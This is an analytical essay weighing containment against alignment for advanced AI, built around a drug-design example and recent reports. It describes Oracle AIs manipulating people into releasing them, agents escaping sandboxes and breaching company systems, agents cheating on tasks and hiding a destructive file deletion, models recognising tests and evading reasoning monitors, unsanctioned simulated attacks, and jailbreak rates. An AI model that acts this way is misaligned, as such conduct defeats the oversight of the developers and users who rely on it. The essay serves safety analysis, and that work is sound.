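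A second version only answers questions. The chemist asks for a molecule, tests the AI's suggestion, types in the result and asks for a better one. If the search takes 500 rounds and the chemist spends ten minutes per round relaying information, that alone takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks.

The third version is an agent with tools. It starts the simulations, instructs the laboratory robot, reads the results and tries again without waiting for the chemist. It may be no more intelligent than the version that answers questions, but it saves the company two weeks per molecule and works at night. A company that isolates its AI loses these benefits every time it uses the AI, but gains from isolation only if the AI would otherwise have done something harmful.

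### The Oracle compromise

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the question-answering design, which they called an Oracle AI, as a compromise. They also considered extra precautions, such as resetting the Oracle after each question so that it couldn't spread a plan over many answers. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Most of the danger comes from an Oracle's answers, which could get it released even if the box has no flaws. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), citing the 2012 paper, lists social manipulation, pretending to be benevolent, blackmail and bribery as ways an Oracle might get itself released. The Oracle might also give answers that subtly change the world until someone lets it out.

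The 2017 paper assumes that the Oracle wants to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would let it do so. It proposes two designs that should be safe anyway.

The first is a "counterfactual" Oracle. Say the drug company asks it how much each of 1,000 molecules will lower blood pressure. For a random 1% of them, a computer hides the answer from everyone, the company tests the molecule without it, and the Oracle earns a score for accuracy. For the other 99%, the chemist reads the answer and the Oracle gets a fixed score whatever it wrote. Manipulating the chemist can't improve its score, so its best policy is to answer accurately in case nobody reads the answer. The company loses the Oracle's help on only about ten molecules.

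This method is surprisingly cheap, but it works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check. It also requires an Oracle that optimizes only its score on the current question, and nobody knows how to make sure a trained model does that.

The second design limits how much the Oracle can transmit. If the chemist lists 1,024 molecules and the Oracle picks one, its answer carries ten bits, compared with about 24,000 for a page of ordinary text. That is too little for the Oracle to argue for its own release. But the company probably wanted a superintelligence to suggest molecules that weren't on the list, and this design prevents that.

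An Oracle may not stay an Oracle, either. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that people can turn essentially any AI into an Oracle by restricting how it interacts with the world. Turning an Oracle into an agent is just as easy, as the makers of AutoGPT showed with GPT-4. A company that owns an Oracle can do this in an afternoon and has a good commercial reason to.

### Agents inside the laboratory

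AI companies have mostly chosen agents and use them heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less total time than humans. To have a person watch every agent, OpenAI would need about three full-time watchers for each member of its research staff.

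The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. That figure had reached $2,400 by the time of OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). This roughly fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The November report estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the results varied by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the complex code that serves models to users.

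OpenAI says people still set the priorities for this research and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the six months before the September report, agents needed human intervention at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. But people usually step in because an agent is stuck or has misunderstood something, and that may not help them notice an agent that is quietly misusing its access.

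OpenAI also reports that its agents are especially good at troubleshooting the systems its research runs on. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

That is a real gain in productivity, but it complicates containment. Suppose the server that enforces the drug company's access rules keeps crashing, and the technician asks the AI to fix it. The AI needs permission to change the server, so it ends up maintaining its own containment. It might then loosen a rule without having to break through anything, either by mistake or because the rule was causing the crashes. If the technician has relied on the AI for a year, there may be nobody left who would notice.

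The company could reserve that server for human technicians. This would be sensible, and fairly cheap while the server is a small part of the system. It gets more expensive as agents write more of the surrounding code, because people then have to understand software they didn't write.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company's precautions change over a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains the model in sandboxed environments. Once staff begin to use the model, OpenAI shifts its emphasis to testing the model's alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour. So by OpenAI's own account, strict containment is mainly for the stage before a model becomes useful.

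### What OpenAI paid in the summer

OpenAI's actions in the months after the Hugging Face break-in are the best evidence so far that a company will give something up for containment. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that provided containers for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

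On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved all work on the model to more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the next week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes this kind of restriction as letting safeguards set the pace of development.

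Work on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the computing power Astra lost. These figures imply that total computing use fell by only about 2%. A company can therefore contain one model fairly cheaply, because its expensive chips stay in use. But this also means that restricting the most dangerous model may slow the company's research as a whole very little, and may speed up work on the second most dangerous one.

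On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was willing to delay and restrict a model it considered this dangerous, but it still released Astra with stronger safeguards rather than keep it contained.

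### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards, whatever it or a government later decides.

Publishing a model's weights can also be good business. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Containing the weights would have meant turning away customers. Once the weights were public, other organizations could run the model on their own machines, which would spread it much further than Moonshot could alone and help it compete with American rivals.

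Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model's benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

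Suppose a leading company discovers that its new model is dangerous and confines it for six months. If these gaps hold, a model that does about as well on the benchmarks could be available for anyone to download before then. The company would have given up six months of sales to protect the public from such models for a shorter time.

The delay may be somewhat longer. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the open models could be further behind than they look. An open model could also match the overall score without having the particular ability that worried the company. Still, even perfect containment would help only until the nearest competitor built a comparable model without it.

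### What Cathedral reached

Keeping weights private helps only if nobody steals them. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Its AI agents got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

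Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems and accessed some customers' contact and account details. Cathedral did not reach the model weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days attacking the company's own software without success, then turned to commercial software that Anthropic used for office work. If so, Anthropic had protected its most valuable systems much better than the ordinary products its sales and personnel departments relied on. Replacing or isolating those products would be another burden of containment, and it would fall on staff who have nothing to do with building AI.

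Cathedral described this as a wake-up call for American business, while Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and broken the programme's rules. Anthropic also said its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, thought the problem was difficult and common but Anthropic could have done better, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

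The weights may still be vulnerable. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so it may not have gone as far as a real thief would. These agents were also breaking in from outside, while an AI already working inside the company, with a staff account and a reason to read Slack, would start several steps ahead.

### When the law makes them pay

Governments have begun to restrict access to strong models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these restrictions amount to licensing, although the official framework is voluntary.

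These restrictions were short, though, and mostly applied to customers. A company that withdraws a model from sale still has it on its own computers, where staff may be using it as an agent.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He did so just as OpenAI was describing how much AI had sped up its research. A company that wants to be careful has reason to prefer a law, since a law holds its rivals to the same rules.

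Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens show what a law requiring containment can achieve. For the most dangerous viruses, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply, filters clean the air that leaves the building, and staff decontaminate all the waste. The US government spent $1.25 billion on one such laboratory in Kansas. American law also requires anyone who keeps certain pathogens to register with the government, pass background checks and report any loss or release. Researchers complain about the burden but comply, and the work continues.

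Laboratories have a fairly good, though far from perfect, record of containing pathogens. Blacksell and colleagues searched public reports for *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024) and found 309 people who had caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped. These are minimum figures, because many accidents never become public. They also leave out Covid-19, whose origin is still disputed.

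Some of the escapes happened at sites that had accepted the need for containment but skimped on maintaining it. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected farms near Pirbright in England, probably because the virus had leaked from old drains at a site shared by a government-funded laboratory and a vaccine maker. People there had known for years that the drains needed work. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the neighbourhood. More than 10,000 people tested positive.

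The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground made a mistake closer to the chemist's problem. For about a decade, it sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation. Some of the spores were alive, and they had gone to nearly 200 laboratories by the time anyone found out in 2015. The walls and filters had worked, but the anthrax left with official approval because the test for live spores wasn't good enough.

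Nobody is known to have become ill from the Dugway samples, and antibiotics can treat anthrax and brucellosis. Pathogens also don't look for weak drains or learn from failed escapes. If biological containment still leaks every year or two despite these advantages, a law requiring AI companies to contain their models equally well would greatly reduce the risk from today's models but would be a weak guarantee against a superintelligence.

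Such a law would also be harder on AI companies. A vaccine maker keeps the live virus in the building and sells a killed or weakened version, so containment protects the public without making the product less useful. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. Customers pay for the same abilities that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or planning a long project.

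## Is alignment a better route to safety?

Alignment would spare AI companies this trade-off. If the drug company's AI reliably pursued the company's goals, the company could connect it to the laboratory robot, the suppliers and the internet, and keep the full benefit of its abilities. A broken barrier would matter much less, because the AI would not try to misuse its freedom. Alignment is therefore the better route if people can achieve it and can tell that they have. The best argument for keeping AI contained is that they can't yet tell.

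| Question | Containment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true? | No route out exists that the AI can find, including through people | The AI has the intended goals and keeps to them in situations nobody has tested |
| Does failure show in time? | Often, if someone is watching, because failed attempts leave traces | Perhaps not, because an AI with bad goals can behave well until it has a good opportunity |
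| What happens as AI gets more capable? | Most barriers get weaker, but fixed physical limits don't | Mistakes in its goals do more damage, and people find its work harder to judge |
| Can anyone check success? | Partly, by testing barriers and proving things about software | Only roughly, from behaviour in tests and a partial view of the model's workings |
| What does it cost in usefulness? | A lot, every time someone uses the AI | Little, and it often makes a better product |
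| Does it protect against human misuse? | Partly, by guarding the weights and restricting who has access | Only if the AI refuses harmful requests and nobody can remove the refusals |

### Options and motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the two routes as controlling an AI's options and controlling its motives. Option control succeeds completely if the AI never has a real chance of taking over. The AI's motives then don't affect the risk of takeover, although the company still has to get useful work out of it. Motive control assumes that the AI will eventually have such chances and requires it to turn down every one.

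Developers can't rehearse that moment. They can leave a fake administrator password in a test environment and reward the drug designer for ignoring it, but they can't give it a real chance to seize the company's computers and then correct it if it tries. They have to hope that its good behaviour in safe tests will carry over to a dangerous situation it has never faced. Option control has a similar problem, as Carlsmith concedes, because the barriers have to hold the first time people depend on them.

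Carlsmith thinks pessimism about boxing has led alignment researchers to neglect option control, especially for AIs around or slightly above human level. That seems right, since developers will face those AIs first, and a barrier that would only delay a superintelligence might stop these weaker systems.

Carlsmith is much less hopeful that people could contain a full superintelligence with help only from weak AIs. A superintelligence could come up with plans no person would think of, so nobody would block them in advance. Even while the AI was carrying out its plans, people might not recognize some of them until it was too late. He expects the defenders to need superhuman AIs of their own.

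A superintelligent guard with bad goals could approve whatever the AI it was guarding wanted, or the two could cooperate. If only one superintelligence can contain another, containment depends on the guard being aligned. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible but not certain. This argument supports Bostrom's view of containment as a stopgap better than the claim that every box eventually leaks does, because it applies even to a closely monitored box.

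Greater capability has mixed effects on alignment, though. A more intelligent AI will better understand what people want, but as Leahy told Greenberg, it may understand perfectly well and not care. People will also find it harder to judge its work, and therefore to reward the right behaviour in training.

### Would anyone notice in time?

OpenAI's agents left traces for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The chance of noticing such traces in time depends partly on how many steps an escape takes. Carlsmith imagines a company that reviews one in every 1,000 of its AI's actions. If the AI needs five bad actions to copy itself out, there is a 99.5% chance that nobody reviews any of them. If it needs 1,000, that chance falls to about 37%.

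A barrier can be useful even if the AI can get past it, because each extra step gives reviewers another chance to catch the AI. But the review has to be fast as well as frequent. If the AI can complete a 1,000-step escape overnight, a reviewer who starts work the next morning will be too late to stop it.

Misalignment may show no signs. If the drug-designing AI had learned the wrong goal but expected to get more freedom next year by pleasing the company, the chemist would see the same work as from an AI with the right goal.

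### Does containment have to come first?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has argued that alignment depends on containment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, in a post that *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes. He added that alignment without containment amounts to "asking nicely". LatestLY (2026) reported the warning on 11 January.

The steering comparison doesn't quite work, because a driver has to control a car that has no destination of its own, whereas an AI that already shared its makers' goals wouldn't need much steering. The argument is stronger if it is about timing. When training ends, nobody knows how the new model will behave. While people find out, the company needs limits that work whatever the model's goals are. Bostrom could accept that, since he also thinks a box is useful before anyone can trust the AI.

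Suleyman has used "containment" in two senses. He told Marketplace (2023) that it meant being able to slow down or completely stop any technology, at any point in its development or use. Under that definition, a law against training a particular model would count. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) is closer to the usual meaning. It defines containment as securing and controlling an AI, and alignment as making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. Suleyman wrote that people would have to do both forever, because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, and that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to do so.

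He doesn't think containment is enough either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he called both containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools. On 30 November 2026 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

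If safety requires both containment and alignment, and nobody has a reassuring answer about either, nobody should be building an unrestricted superintelligence now. Suleyman's premises therefore lead close to Leahy's conclusion, even though Suleyman heads a team trying to build a more limited kind of superintelligence.

### How well aligned are today's models?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

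The results vary enormously. These come from the tracker, Faisal and a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

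Some of the most capable models cheat least, which is good news for alignment in one respect because it means cheating doesn't have to increase with ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. The exact ranking is less certain, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even a 0.8% rate of cheating adds up for a company that uses many agents. If the drug company gave its AI 10,000 tasks a day and the rate held, the AI would cheat about 80 times a day. Most of these cases would probably be minor, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would turn down a real chance to escape.

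Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have been less reassuring. Some models cheated in every one of its capability evaluations, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In September 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assignment during a simulated hacking exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

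Models can also sometimes tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but it may have behaved well there because it recognized them. That possibility makes its score harder to interpret, though nobody has shown that this happened.

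Suppose a model has bad goals and misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognize a test. If it recognizes 95% of tests, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 of them. If it recognizes 99.9%, its chance is about 90%, and a clean record is almost worthless as evidence that its goals are good. Each additional test of the same kind would add little, so testers would do better to find out how the model recognizes the tests.

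Researchers could get round this problem if they could read a model's goals directly, but progress has been mixed. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Translating its internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

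Reading what models write as they reason is also becoming less reliable. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Leahy overlooks the new tools when he claims that people understand these systems less and less, but he was right that greater capability can make models harder to read.

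AI may speed up alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

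All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again. AI does this kind of work best, but it is much less clear that it can choose the right problem or judge whether a safety plan makes sense. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. The estimate for people was 77%, and guessing would have scored 50%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

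Hidden bad goals are hard to address with this method, because the score would be based on behaviour that the AI can fake. Automated research could greatly reduce everyday cheating and still leave developers unsure whether a model was waiting for an opportunity to act on such goals.

### Using both

Google DeepMind's safety plan uses both alignment and containment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two lines of defence against an AI that knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend. The first is to train the model well, and the second is to build security around it on the assumption that the training has failed. The developer would treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like a bank employee who could be working for thieves, and would limit and monitor its access.

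Containment makes it safer to find out whether a model is aligned. In AISI's September test, another AI simulated the whole setting, so GPT-6 Astra's attacks had no real victims. That was a better way to learn about such behaviour than the July test on the real internet, which drew in a volunteer programmer. However, a model may find a simulated world easier to recognize as a test.

Partial alignment also makes containment easier. Suppose the drug company runs 10,000 tasks a day and its monitor catches nine cheats in ten. A model that cheats on 62.8% of tasks would cheat 6,280 times a day, and the monitor would miss 628 of those. A model that cheats on 0.8% would cheat 80 times, and the monitor would miss eight. Staff could investigate most of the 72 cheats it caught, but they would probably start ignoring alerts if they got more than 5,600 a day.

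But alignment and containment can fail together if a model behaves well only while someone is watching. A company might test the model in a sealed environment, find nothing wrong and give it more access. OpenAI follows a similar sequence when it eases containment. A misleading test result would then lead the company to remove barriers it still needed. An air gap avoids this problem as long as the company keeps it, but a good test result is the usual reason for removing it.

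Shah and colleagues warn of a related risk, that developers might be tempted to train a model to avoid whatever its monitor flags. If the monitor flags the drug-design AI for opening other teams' files, training could teach the AI to leave the files alone, or to open them without the monitor noticing. Both behaviors would get the same reward, and in the second case the company would have trained its AI to evade the monitor.

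DeepMind's plan covers AIs that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks from superintelligence to future work. They assume that AI abilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research, which would let people test safeguards at each stage. They also expect human supervision alone to become inadequate and plan to use AI to help supervise AI.

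This plan is sensible for the next few generations of models, but it doesn't address Leahy's question about what happens after them. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that the companies lack compelling evidence that the plans will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which would leave little time to collect that evidence.

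### Would a box make an AI hostile?

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, thinks containment could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. In a 2023 debate with Leahy, he predicted that an AI would resent anyone who kept it in a box and told it what it couldn't do, and would eventually kill them. He would instead treat it as an equal, be nice to it and hope for the best.

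Hotz's approach works only if the AI reacts to confinement roughly as a human prisoner would, responds to kindness with goodwill, and becomes powerful enough for its attitude to matter. The second assumption is the weakest. An AI that cares only about finding molecules has no more reason to return a favour than to hold a grudge. If an AI does respond to kindness with goodwill, its motives must already include something like gratitude, so Hotz is relying on alignment without saying how to achieve it.

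Suleyman takes nearly the opposite view. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "AIs are not conscious" in September 2026 and warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. Even if he is right about consciousness, that doesn't fully answer Hotz. Human writing contains many prisoners who hate their jailers, and a model that learned from it might imitate them without feeling anything. An AI also doesn't need resentment to be dangerous in a box, since OpenAI's agents broke out mainly to get a better score.

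Carlsmith has a more careful version of Hotz's idea, which is to reward an AI for cooperating. By the earlier reasoning about when an escape is worth trying, an AI that could achieve 30% of its aims inside the box would gain from an attempt with a 40% chance of success. If the company let it achieve 50%, perhaps by giving it spare computing time for its own projects, the same attempt would no longer be worthwhile.

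The company would have to know what the AI wanted, and the AI would have to believe that the company would keep its promise. Carlsmith also notes that the reward has little effect if the AI can easily get more by taking over. A smaller reward would therefore be enough if better containment cut the chance of escape from 40% to 20%. This suggests that Hotz is wrong to treat kindness as an alternative to containment.

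### Aligned with whom?

Hotz worries less about AI than about a few people having a superintelligence when he doesn't. He wants everyone to have one, and he wants his own at home, on his side, to protect him from other people's manipulation. Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than one nobody controlled. But he didn't expect anybody to have one on their side unless someone first solved the technical problem. Otherwise, he said, superintelligences would fight or cooperate with one another and ignore people.

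Their exchange shows that "alignment" is ambiguous, because an AI can be aligned with its user or with its developer. If the user is a terrorist, an AI becomes more dangerous the more faithfully it does what the user wants. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests, which aligns the models with the developer against the user.

These refusals are imperfect. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 of them would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's. In practice, a developer can notice repeated attempts and block the account. Shah and colleagues also recommend giving dangerous abilities only to vetted users and protecting the weights from theft. These measures limit what people can access, so they have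 more in common with containment than with alignment.

Alignment techniques don't help once the weights are public. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that someone could retrain an open model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful to people seeking pandemic agents.

Nielsen goes further and doubts that alignment is the right goal at all. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whoever or whatever used it. Deep knowledge of biology can produce both medicines and weapons, and a world with a cheap way to kill most people would be in serious trouble even if every AI did exactly what it was told. He compares alignment researchers to an aspiring Olympic swimmer with weak arms, who may need to strengthen them but will end up a weightlifter by doing nothing else.

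Nielsen also thinks alignment work has brought the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It later made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen worries about alignment's low commercial cost, which looks like its great advantage over containment. Companies will pay for alignment because it helps them sell more powerful models.

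The history is plausible, but it doesn't show how much alignment research mattered. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make chatbots polite and might soon have found another way to do it. The history also covers only one technique, and research into detecting hidden goals would probably do less for sales.

Nielsen says he isn't arguing for unaligned superintelligence, and accepts that keeping control might help. He thinks the best objection is that laws, police, screening of biological orders and friendly AIs could together stop misuse, just as institutions have coped with many earlier technologies. He replies that they may not adapt fast enough. Whether they do depends on how quickly AI improves and how much easier it makes attack than defence, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

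Nielsen's criticism applies to containment too, because the people who control a contained AI have all the power he worries about. He would rather people strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies, though he admits he can't see a complete path from there to safety.

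## Would limits on what is built be safer than either?

Leahy doubts that anyone will be able to contain or align a superintelligence in time, and concludes that nobody should build one. That leaves open what people could safely build instead, and who would stop them from building anything unsafe. He worked on a safer kind of AI at Conjecture and now works on the law at ControlAI.

### A program with its reasons attached

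Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, from February 2023, describes AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It would have to imitate the way people reason, but not their brain cells. Developers could still use neural networks for some parts, but would use as few as possible and keep track of where they were. Conjecture called computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and wanted to minimize it.

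On Clearer Thinking that June, Leahy gave the example of someone who can't code and asks GPT-4 for a program. They can't tell whether the code does what they asked or something malicious. They can ask GPT-4 to explain it, but if they delete the explanation and ask again, they may get a completely different one. Both explanations may be unrelated to how the model arrived at the code. A cognitive emulation system would deliver the program with a "causal reasoning trace", a record of each decision and the evidence and logic behind it. The user could pick any step and ask why, and keep asking until they reached a fact.

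The trace would be useful only if its steps were the ones that actually produced the program, with none left out, and a person could follow each of them. Somebody would also have to read it. If a program depends on 10,000 steps and one of them is malicious, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 99% chance of missing it.

Leahy thought such a system was possible because science already works this way. He said he didn't know how every part of his computer worked, but some engineer could explain each part, because thousands of people had to explain their work to one another to build it. Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain and only find checkable arguments afterwards. Leahy largely agreed, and said language models could supply most of the intuition while the reasoning around them stayed explicit.

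That works well if a later check can catch a bad hunch, as it can with a mathematical proof. It would help the drug company less, because the trace could show how the AI tested a molecule in the simulator but not whether the simulator's predictions would hold for patients.

Human-level ability is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Leahy wanted to give a person about a thousand human-level AIs, rather than one AI a thousand times smarter, and said these AIs couldn't invent anything John von Neumann couldn't. But in the same interview he argued that a thousand von Neumanns could probably destroy the world. A cognitive emulation presumably differs from a von Neumann in that it would not be an agent, so a person would have to supply its goals.

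The safety of a cognitive emulation would therefore depend heavily on the person using it. Leahy said that if you ask an aligned system to shoot you in the foot, it brings you flowers, whereas a cognitive emulation takes off the whole leg. He also expected that someone could break the system's limits by running it in a loop, the way AutoGPT ran GPT-4. Breaking the limits would often make the system more powerful, which gives people a reason to try.

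Conjecture also presented the approach on its website as a way to automate workflows, using language models sparingly and training them for specific tasks. Leahy, who ran the company until 2026, called a complete cognitive emulation system hypothetical in 2023. Conjecture seems not to have built one since, given his recent statements that nobody knows how to control AI.

### Aligned, corrigible or just bounded

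On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2025, Leahy and Alfour discussed alignment, corrigibility and boundedness as three levels of AI safety. Suppose the drug company's AI has found a molecule that scores well in the simulator but would hurt patients. An aligned AI that knew this would reject the molecule. A corrigible one might keep recommending it, but would stop when the chemist told it to. A bounded one might ignore the chemist, but would lack the ability to do much more, such as take over the laboratory's computers.

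Cognitive emulation was mainly an attempt at boundedness, the approach that relies least on an AI's motives. Boundedness resembles what Bostrom calls stunting. Unlike an air gap, a limit on ability stays with the model if somebody copies the weights, at least until they retrain it or connect it to better tools.

*Bounded AI might be viable* describes a laboratory assistant much like the drug company's. It could read the literature, search for drug candidates and design experiments, but it would be bad at modelling human psychology and unable to copy itself. A trusted person or a simpler automated system would check every experiment before it ran. The post also discusses a less serious proposal to train a scientist AI entirely in Sumerian and have a weaker AI translate only its medical findings. If the scientist AI escaped, it would have trouble persuading anybody, and any new Sumerian text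 online would look suspicious.

Today's models have uneven abilities, as Patel's example of the video editor shows. But developers mostly discover these weaknesses by accident, and a weakness nobody chose could disappear in the next version. The post also concedes that people have strong incentives to give a useful AI more freedom, or to follow the letter of a limit and ignore its purpose.

### A Narrow Path

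ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) would make limits like these compulsory. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Countries would first prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, then build international institutions to keep the ban stable, and finally develop powerful AI that stays under human control. Miotti said the planners chose 20 years partly to make themselves ask whether their measures would work for that long.

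*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's four conditions:

- No AIs improve other AIs.
- No AIs can break out of their environment.
- No AIs are unbounded, meaning that developers can't say in advance what they will be unable to do.
- No AIs reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

Miotti considers the rule against AIs that can break out essential, because an AI that can leave its environment can get around every other limit. He would make the company prove that its model can't break out. A company that found this ability would have to remove or constrain it, and if that proved impossible, the model "shouldn't be around". His example was OpenAI's o1, which in September 2024 got out of one layer of its test environment, though not off the server, to complete a broken hacking challenge.

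The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have failed this test in the sandbox they had. But an AI's ability to break out also depends on its environment. The same agents might have passed behind an air gap, so a regulator would have to approve a model together with its environment, and check again whenever either changed. Astra would be an especially hard case, because OpenAI released it despite rating its hacking abilities as critical.

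Miotti, like Leahy, compares AI with bridges to explain the rule against unbounded AI. AlphaFold would probably satisfy the rule, because it only predicts the structure of proteins. A company could also show that a general model won't help with chemical weapons by training it on no chemistry, but a drug company couldn't use that model.

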